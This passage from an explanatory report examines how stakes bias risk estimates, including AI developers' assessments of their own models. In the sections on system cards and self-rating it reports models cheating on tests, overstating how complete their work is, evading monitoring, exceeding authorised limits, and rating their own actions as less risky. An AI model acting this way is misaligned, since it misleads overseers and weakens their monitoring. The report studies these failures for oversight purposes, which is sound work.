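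A new product may have no reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Choosing those projects takes a great deal of judgement. A class in which the feared event has never happened isn't much help either. If 30 earlier products caused no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% per product, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that 30 products in a row would cause none. If the new product is more powerful than those 30, their record is even weaker evidence about its risk.

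### Estimate, discuss, revise, average

When a company lacks relevant past cases, it has to rely on judgement, and several people's judgement is usually better than one person's. The IDEA protocol combines experts' judgements in the four stages it is named after: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone, usually in the four-step format. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

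The order matters because people who hear a senior colleague's figure first may stay close to it. The discussion is mainly for exchanging evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, so the experts don't have to agree. The three engineers in the release case, who answered 3%, 6% and 21%, might discover that the first left out the old factory's devices and the third counted cosmetic faults. If they then revise their answers to 8%, 9% and 13%, the average is still 10%, but they are now all answering the same question.

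Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 future quantities and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual forecasts, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence that the protocol works for people trying to be right, but it doesn't show what happens when everyone in the group wants the same answer.

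Averaging treats a careless expert the same as a careful one. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead weights the experts by their performance on test questions from the same field, to which the interviewer knows the answers. An expert earns a high weight by giving ranges that are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Experts who do badly can receive no weight at all. If the three engineers who first said 3%, 6% and 21% earn weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined estimate is

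0.2 × 3% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.6 × 21% = 14.4%

A manager who wants a low figure can no longer discard the 21% as an outlier if the company sets the weighting rule before anyone answers. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies that used the method, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to calculate them. The advantage was smaller when they tested the weights on questions they had held back.

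A more basic problem is that, as with calibration training, engineers who score well on neutral questions may still have a motivated bias towards their company's own device. Cooke's method could then give their biased estimates extra weight. The test should therefore include questions in which the engineers have a similar stake, such as the failure rates of the company's earlier products.

### Ten people with the same stake

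Suppose the true chance of failure is 10%, and ten engineers each want the release enough to lower their estimates by 5 percentage points. They also make individual errors, so their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%. Averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared bias, so the result is 5%.

In general, if every estimate contains a shared bias b and an independent error with standard deviation s, the average of n estimates has

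typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With b at 5 points and s at 3 points:

| Estimators | Shared bias | Individual error left in the average | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.0 points |

A larger panel can mislead people, since a hundred answers centred on 5% look more convincing than one. Discussion among the engineers doesn't help if they all left out the same evidence for the same reason.

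The panel therefore needs people with different stakes. If five of the ten engineers work for a rival and overstate the risk by 5 points, their bias cancels that of the company's engineers and the average is the correct 10%. If the rival's engineers overstate it by only 2 points, the average is still 1.5 points too low. Nobody knows the size of these biases in advance, so the company should report each group's average separately before combining them. Readers can then see that the company's engineers averaged 5% and the rival's 12%, and can investigate the disagreement, which they couldn't detect from the combined average of 8.5% alone.

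### Expert panels on AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, uses the IDEA protocol because there is little data on harm caused by AI. It divides a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges.

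Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve security tasks of a given difficulty. They gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder.

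Having nine experts work on one scenario took considerable effort, so the researchers also used AI language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they tended to give lower figures for quantities, predicted a lower total risk, and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

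A company could cheaply average estimates from a hundred simulated experts, but if they all come from one language model, they have learned from the same data and may share errors that averaging won't remove. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular.

Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought a useful estimate requires knowledge of both AI and the field at risk, such as biology or computer security. Few people have both. Good general forecasters might partly make up for the shortage, but nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions.

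Excluding people with industry ties would make the shortage worse, because many people who understand the newest models learned about them by building or testing them for a developer. Security specialists can have the opposite stake if their employers sell protection against attacks. For some questions, it may be impossible to assemble a panel with no stake. A more realistic approach is to publish each member's ties, include people with opposing stakes, and show whether their estimates differ accordingly.

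Researchers also cannot yet check these panels against the catastrophes they are estimating, because those catastrophes have never happened. They therefore can't provide the questions with known answers that Cooke's method needs. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model against controlled trials, such as those that measure how much an AI model helps novices complete a hacking task. If a panel predicted the results of such a trial before it began, researchers could use the results to weight the experts and to see within months whether those who work for developers tend to guess too low.

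## How AI developers estimate the capability and risk of their own models

Most estimates of what a new AI model can do, and how dangerous it is, come from the company that built it. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that developers still do much of the testing internally. The tests are often inconclusive, which leaves a lot to the judgement of the company's staff. Some of their choices have made models look less dangerous. But developers have also published findings that hurt them, and we don't know how much their stake in the results affects their conclusions.

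### From test results to a verdict

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes its tests and conclusions. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published one for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model covers several dangers, including the possibility that AI will take over AI research and greatly speed it up. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for this danger if either of two things is true:

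- Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

Anthropic didn't run the automated research tasks it had used for earlier models, and relied on four other kinds of evidence of its own:

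| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research tasks | Not run, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them | No longer informative |
| CoBench, a test on engineering problems that its staff had once solved | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Claude Mythos 5 | Below the 85% that a full replacement for staff should reach |
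| An index that combines many benchmarks | 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) | In line with other recent models |
| Internal measures of research speed | Mostly redacted | No sustained doubling |
| Staff's own use of the model | Described in general terms | Not close to replacing researchers |

Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, and named its staff's experience as the most significant reason. The conclusion may well be right, since METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also examined the model and thought it probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the staff's experience is also the hardest evidence for a reader to check, because the card gives no count of staff opinions and quotes no examples.

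Anthropic collected cases in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher. For instance, the model often stated guesses as facts or exaggerated how complete its work was. The card doesn't describe a similar collection of cases in which the model did as well as a researcher. A list of failures can show that a model has weaknesses, but not what share of its tasks they affect.

### How hard the company tries

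A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The software used to run the model can make a large difference. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which people can solve every task. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

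Both scores are accurate. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use the standard software. A risk assessment should give more weight to the higher one, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best software they can get. However, a developer has an incentive to do the opposite and quote 99.9% in an announcement and 62.7% in a safety case.

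Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2026 and reported the less convenient figure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a task in which the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic had set a limit of a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. The model made the code 427 times faster when it had new software around it. In the usual set-up it achieved less than half that speedup, which would have kept it below the limit.

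The choice of which version to test can also hide a model's abilities. In the biological tests for Mythos 5.1, experts generally used an earlier version without safety training, so that it would refuse fewer requests. They found that it rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic treated these weaknesses as reasons the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It said the released version had similar weaknesses, but it suspected they were somewhat worse in the tested version, and this modestly reduced its confidence.

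### Scoring the results and choosing a comparison

Testers have to decide how to score a task when the model cheats, for example by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 53% (45 of 85) if the testers exclude the tasks where it cheated.

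The way testers treat cheating affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If all the tasks in the example take a person ten hours, the model's time horizon is below ten hours by the first method and above it by the other two. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating cheating, and warned that the figures were not robust. Outside testers such as METR, which doesn't sell the model, also face this choice. Publishing all three results lets readers see how much the choice changes the estimate.

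Whether a model shows accelerating progress can also depend on which earlier models the developer compares it with. On Anthropic's benchmark index, Mythos 5.1 is above the trend line for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, but it shows no acceleration compared with the models released since then. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that moved the whole line up. This explanation fits the data, but a company could give it after every jump. Anthropic could make the test stricter by stating in advance what score for its next model would count as an acceleration.

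In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. They scored only slightly higher than the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its outside partner that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

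In this exercise, the model seems to have replaced specialist knowledge, though only on one problem and with very few teams. But the threshold for novel weapons refers to world-leading specialists, and none of the experts who tested the model for weapons work rated it at that level. The result is therefore more alarming if the relevant comparison is an ordinary specialist rather than one of the best in the world.

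### Thresholds that change as models improve

The wording of that threshold had changed earlier in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post about another of Anthropic's system cards, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the threshold once covered any model that could significantly help people create novel weapons, but now covers only a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He calls the new version strictly harder to cross, and notes that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the card. He also doubts that a shortage of such experts is the only important barrier to making a weapon. If he is right, a model could make an attack much more likely without crossing the threshold.

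Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short, but thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future. By September, the threshold's first condition was that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would meet the February threshold but not this condition.

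The change may have been partly an improvement, even though it removed a threshold that Anthropic expected to cross soon. A model can meet the new threshold's second condition by speeding up research without replacing everyone who does it, a danger that Anthropic had previously covered with a separate, higher threshold. METR had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

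Anthropic changed the warning threshold for a virology test in the Opus 4.6 card, but the change made no difference to the result. In the test, experts used the model to help them write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought even a few errors would stop someone from carrying out the instructions. The average was 6.6, so the model would have passed under either threshold. Anthropic also published the old threshold, so readers can check this.

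### Sixteen members of staff

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had done so well on Anthropic's automated research tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the entry-level threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better software and tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers, some of which seemed inconsistent with their other responses. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The card reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

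METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this survey and found that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR therefore thought it more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer the question.

Asking people to explain surprising answers is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only on the answers past the threshold, much as the students in the saliva experiment repeated only the unwelcome test. This kind of follow-up can lower the number of worrying answers but can't raise it. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

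The survey had other problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Staff also read on the form that it would help the company rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

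Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many worrying answers would be enough, saying only that a model past the threshold should receive "many" positive responses. The five initial answers made up 31% of the sample, but without a set cutoff there is no way to tell whether that counts as many.

The choice of whom to survey also mattered. Earlier surveys focused on the staff who used the models most, while this one deliberately included others. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and were lower than in the earlier surveys. Anthropic argued that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but also recognised that people need experience with a model to know what it can do. There are good reasons for either choice, so a company could pick whichever gives the more convenient answer.

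METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. Five months later, in *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the autonomy tests had become too easy to be useful and that the company was "going on vibes".

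### Misjudging one's own speed

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them even if they didn't build it. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

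The developers didn't own the tools and had little to gain from praising them, so the trial suggests that surveys of AI's benefits can be wrong without any motivated bias. Perhaps working with AI feels easier, and people mistake that ease for speed. If so, surveying only staff who own no shares in the company wouldn't solve the problem.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025, when the tools had improved. In results published in February 2026, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for newly recruited ones, though neither estimate ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. So the slowdown found in 2025 isn't a good guide to current models. But the follow-up doesn't explain the gap between felt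 and measured speed in the first trial, so it doesn't restore confidence in self-reports.

In a staff survey at Anthropic, respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it suspects these estimates were too high. Such an error would make a model look closer to the threshold, which runs against Anthropic's interest in keeping the model below it.

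Anthropic estimated that the model's effect on overall progress was less than a doubling. A simple model shows how both figures could be right. If AI makes a fraction f of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/4)

Research goes 1.6 times as fast when f is 50% and 2.1 times as fast when f is 70%. The speedup passes 2 when f reaches two-thirds. This isn't Anthropic's method, but it shows that a modest change in one assumption can move the estimate across the threshold of 2, even if everyone reports their own productivity correctly. The step from personal productivity to overall progress therefore needs as much scrutiny as the survey.

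### Models that rate their own work

Developers also use AI models to judge AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had produced the ratings.

If those models overrate Claude's contribution, 26% is too high. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, but a change of rater between the two months might explain part of it. The simplest check would be for one rater to grade work from both months without knowing the dates, and to compare its ratings with human ratings.

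*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested 10 models on 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and tasks on a computer. Models gave lower risk ratings to actions they had apparently just taken than to the same actions attributed to another model. For example, after the researchers forced a model to click a phishing link, it rated the click as 20% less risky than when it judged the action in isolation. A reduction of that size would lower a rating of 5 out of 10 to 4, which would not trigger an alarm set at 4.5.

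In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied what triggers this bias. It appeared when the action was in one of the model's own messages in the conversation, but not when it was in one of the user's. Nobody had to tell the model that the action was its own.

A developer can easily miss this bias. According to a summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong, the bias is often weak or absent when researchers test a model on a fixed set of actions by other models. A company could run such a test, conclude that its model is a fair judge, and then have the model monitor its own actions, which it judges more leniently.

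*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity researchers told them was theirs, even when it was false. This preference affected how they judged job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots. So a company that uses Claude to compare Claude with a rival should hide from it which model is which.

Telling the rater to be fair probably won't be enough. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructing models to ignore biasing information failed and sometimes made matters worse, but that a model could make fairer decisions by consulting a copy of itself that had never seen the information. The engineer in the release case can't consult a version of themselves that never worked on the device, but a developer can easily ask a fresh copy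 of the model to rate the action as if someone else had taken it.

A fresh copy of a model can still have expectations that bias its analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) reports 1,800 runs, across three subjects, in which four AI agents analysed identical data with different labels. In the medical task, agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure always did cause it, but agents were most likely to find this when the exposure was labelled alcohol and least likely when it was labelled Covid-19 vaccination. They could hide the effect by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure, such as follow-up visits. Giving agents less freedom in the analysis reduced the difference between labels but didn't remove it.

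Yang describes some of this behaviour as motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect an earlier belief. A belief isn't necessarily a preference, so the bias may be cognitive rather than motivated. It would still matter if a developer asked a model to assess its successor and the model already expected the successor to be safe. The developer should fix the method of analysis in advance and also have the model analyse the same data under neutral labels.

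CoBench is less exposed to these problems than a general request for a rating, because the model that grades the answers compares them with a cause that engineers have already identified. Anthropic also tests whether its models favour their own work, but a test under one set of conditions may not cover how Anthropic uses them as graders elsewhere.

### Findings that hurt the developer

Developers sometimes report bad results and declare thresholds crossed, even when doing so goes against their interests. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to outside users to do so. It also rated the model "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity, and reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is otherwise severely critical of the release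 but praises OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement result.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared when acting as an agent.

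Some of these admissions cost the companies more than others. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards, so crossing the threshold didn't stop the company from selling it. Withholding a model is more expensive. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The shelved release is better evidence that an unwelcome finding can change a decision, but it is only one case.

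Some critics think that developers gain by exaggerating danger, because a model that sounds too powerful to release attracts investors and strict safety rules may burden smaller competitors. The argument is plausible, but if critics treat high estimates as advertising and low ones as an excuse to release, no estimate could count in a developer's favour.

A better test for bias is to compare what a company tells different audiences about the same ability. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that the model had helped a tester finish in under a day a software migration that would have taken a team weeks. The system card, published the same day, described the model as far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. We would expect these claims from a company that wants to look capable to customers and safe to regulators. But both could be true, because a software migration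 has a clear measure of success and research often doesn't. A reviewer would need two estimates of the same task to find a bias.

Another test, suggested earlier for changes to definitions and limits, is to list a company's choices and see which way they ran:

| Anthropic's choice in 2026 | How it made the models look |
|---|---|
| Followed up only the survey answers past the threshold | Less capable |
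| Surveyed staff beyond the heaviest users | Less capable |
| Made the virology limit harder to reach | Less dangerous, though the result was the same |
| Narrowed the threshold for novel weapons | Less dangerous |
| Reported the best result on the code task, from a new set-up | More capable |
| Treated recent models as able to help make known biological weapons, despite its doubts | More dangerous |
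| Raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models | More dangerous |

The choices about survey methods and limits tended to help Anthropic, while its reporting and its response to uncertainty were often cautious. Seven choices are too few to establish a pattern, especially since critics are more likely to notice the ones that help the company. A fair count would require listing every such choice in several system cards before judging whether each one helped the company.

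### Which remedies developers use

Anthropic documents several protections against bias. It publishes thresholds and compares its models with them. In February, one internal team assessed the risk, another criticised its report, and the company's responsible scaling officer and chief executive made the final decision. The second team makes weak arguments harder to overlook, but everyone in this process worked for Anthropic. The company also names outside evaluators who test its models before release.

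The accounts of the research threshold in the February and September cards don't mention other remedies, such as calibration training for the staff who judge the models, a reward for accurate estimates, or a record of how accurate each person's past judgements were. They also don't describe asking staff to list the weaknesses in the case that the model is below the threshold. This would be easy to try, although the evidence from litigants on whether it reduces bias is mixed. Staff could start by writing down the most impressive research the model had done for them, to balance the collection of its failures.

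Anthropic could also have used the February survey to start building a track record. The survey was about what would be possible within three months, so in May the company could have given the improved model a set of entry-level jobs and compared the results with the 16 answers. A good test would have required choosing the jobs in February and making a serious effort to improve the tools. Otherwise, the pessimistic answers might have looked right only because nobody had built the software the model needed.

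## Giving the estimate to someone without a stake

A company that can't remove its engineer's stake can ask someone else for the estimate. How much this helps depends on who chooses that person, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. In an experiment with pollution audits in India, auditors gave far fewer false reports once the factories no longer hired them. AI developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices in 2026, but the developers still choose the evaluators and negotiate what they may see.

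These are the five main options, from weakest to strongest. A company can combine them. The order is partly a judgement, because nobody has tested all five against each other.

| Arrangement | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the stake | The reader knows about it | The estimator is as biased as before, or more so |
| Add an internal reviewer | A second person examines the estimate | The reviewer works for the same company |
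| Hire an outside assessor | The assessor has no product to sell | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Let a third party choose and pay the assessor | An unwelcome report doesn't cost the assessor work | The assessor can still be careless or take a bribe |
| Recheck a sample of the work | A false report may come to light | Some estimates have nothing that anyone can measure again |

### Disclosing the stake

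The release form could include, next to the engineer's 4%, the sentence "The author of this estimate receives a bonus if the device goes on sale." Adding it is easy and seems fair to the reader. But the disclosure only helps if readers know how far to adjust the estimate and the engineer doesn't change the estimate in response.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants briefly saw several jars of coins from a distance and guessed the value of the coins in each, earning more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had examined each jar up close sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

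| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Amount by which guessers marked down the advice | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made guessers more sceptical, and they marked the advice down by another $2.67. But the advisers raised their advice by $4.00, so the guesses were still $1.33 higher than without disclosure. The guesses were also less accurate, which left the people disclosure was supposed to protect worse off.

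The researchers suggest that advisers felt less guilty about exaggerating once guessers had been warned. Advisers may also have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount their advice. Either reason could apply to the engineer. Suppose the engineer would write 5% on an ordinary form and the reader would accept it. If the form discloses the bonus, the engineer might write 3%, and a reader who adds one percentage point for bias would arrive at 4%, which is further than 5% from the engineer's honest estimate of 10%.

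The guessers in this experiment had to rely on the advice and couldn't punish a bad adviser. Church and Kuang (2009) changed both conditions in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. Each investor chose how much money to put into a risky asset. If the investor then estimated an unknown value accurately, the investment doubled; otherwise it halved. The adviser knew more about the value and earned more when the investor's estimate was higher, but only if the investor had put in some money. In some pairs, the investor could also pay to have the adviser fined for bad advice.

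A purely selfish investor would never pay to fine an adviser, because the investor gets nothing back, but advisers still seem to have expected some investors to do it. Disclosing advisers' pay did not by itself make the advice more biased in this setting, but it didn't meaningfully reduce the bias either. When investors could also impose a fine, the advice became much less biased and the investors' judgements became more accurate.

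So a company should disclose the stake and also give someone the power to act on it. The investors learned the true value, though, and could tell which advice had been bad. When the outcome comes too late to judge the advice, a penalty has to depend on something visible earlier, such as whether the estimator left the old factory's failures out of the calculation.

### A reviewer inside the company

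A second engineer at the company who didn't design the device has less reason to defend it, and knows far more about it than an outsider would. Companies can arrange this quickly and without revealing secrets to outsiders. The reviewer should write down an estimate before seeing the first engineer's figure, because people stay too close to a number they have seen, even when they know it is slanted. Church and Kuang give this as the reason readers don't adjust enough for a disclosed conflict of interest.

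The reviewer still has a stake in the company's success, and the company can ignore, move or dismiss a reviewer whose conclusions it dislikes. NASA, for example, disbanded the team that gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, in The Next Web, describes the break-up of the preparedness team as the third time OpenAI had taken apart a safety group. The reorganisation may have had innocent causes, and it doesn't show that OpenAI was suppressing the team's findings. But staff who have seen three such groups broken up have a reason to keep their managers happy.

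A company that pays the reviewer's salary can't remove this stake, but it can weaken it by having the reviewer report to the board instead of the head of the product, and by recording every estimate that managers overrule.

### Outside assessors who need the next contract

An outside estimator can still depend financially on those it assesses, as credit-rating agencies do. These agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, they sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issue the bonds, which want high ratings so that they can borrow at lower interest rates.

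The two largest agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the agencies' ratings of the same bonds during the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Other things changed in the 1970s, but both agencies were rating the same bonds in the same economy, so the pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

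The consequences were much larger in the market for bonds backed by home loans. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies also relied on poor models of house prices, which would have caused many downgrades even without a conflict of interest. But an agency that rated the risk accurately would have lost business to one that didn't, because a bank could take its next bond elsewhere.

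This pressure can be large even if nobody at the company threatens the assessor. Suppose an outside assessor charges the device company $200,000 a year, and has a 90% chance of keeping the client each year after a favourable report but a 50% chance after an unfavourable one. Over the next five years, the assessor can expect 3.7 more annual contracts in the first case and 1.0 in the second. The unfavourable report therefore costs the assessor about $540,000 in expected fees, about 2.7 times the fee for writing it.

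The agencies argued that a reputation for accuracy was worth more to them than any one client. Concern for reputation does limit bias when an assessor has many clients and errors come to light quickly, but it has much less effect when a few large clients provide most of the income and errors take years to appear.

In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a third party would assign rating agencies to some bonds. The commission did so but didn't adopt the system. The best evidence on how such a system might work comes from the regulation of pollution.

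### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who had to be on the regulator's approved list. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Over two years, 240 factories kept the usual system while another 233, chosen at random, moved to a new one with four changes:

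- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was more than factories usually paid, and enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from outside the audit firms returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with these rechecks earned more.

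The engineers also took measurements at factories under the usual system, so the researchers could check its auditors' accuracy. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6% of readings falsely reported.

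Factories also polluted less, which matters because better estimates are only worth paying for if somebody acts on them. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and could now see who they were.

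Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They reported honestly at the factories assigned to them and falsely at the factories that had hired them. That makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest or more skilled people. It also suggests strategic misreporting, since an auditor who sincerely misread an instrument would have misread it everywhere. (Some may have skipped the measurement and made up a number.)

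So the experiment is strong evidence on how to discourage lying, but weaker evidence on sincere distortion. Still, an assessor who never wanted the release has no motive to lower a 10% estimate to 4%. The lawsuit experiments on timing suggest the same.

### Why nobody can say which change mattered

Every factory in the new system got the random assignment, the central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks together, so their effects can't be separated. Pay for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect either, because auditors had also had a year to learn that the rechecks were real.

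The changes may also depend on one another. Central payment removes the auditor's reason to please a factory but gives no reason to work hard, so an auditor on a fixed fee could save money by not visiting the factory. Rechecks deal with that problem, but on their own they might fail if the factory could pay more for a false report than the auditor would lose when caught.

Suppose an auditor gains $1,000 from a false report, and engineers recheck one report in five. The penalty for being caught must exceed $5,000 for a single false report to lose the auditor money on average. The chance that ten false reports will all escape a recheck is only 11% (0.8¹⁰), and the regulator can refuse to assign more factories to an auditor it catches.

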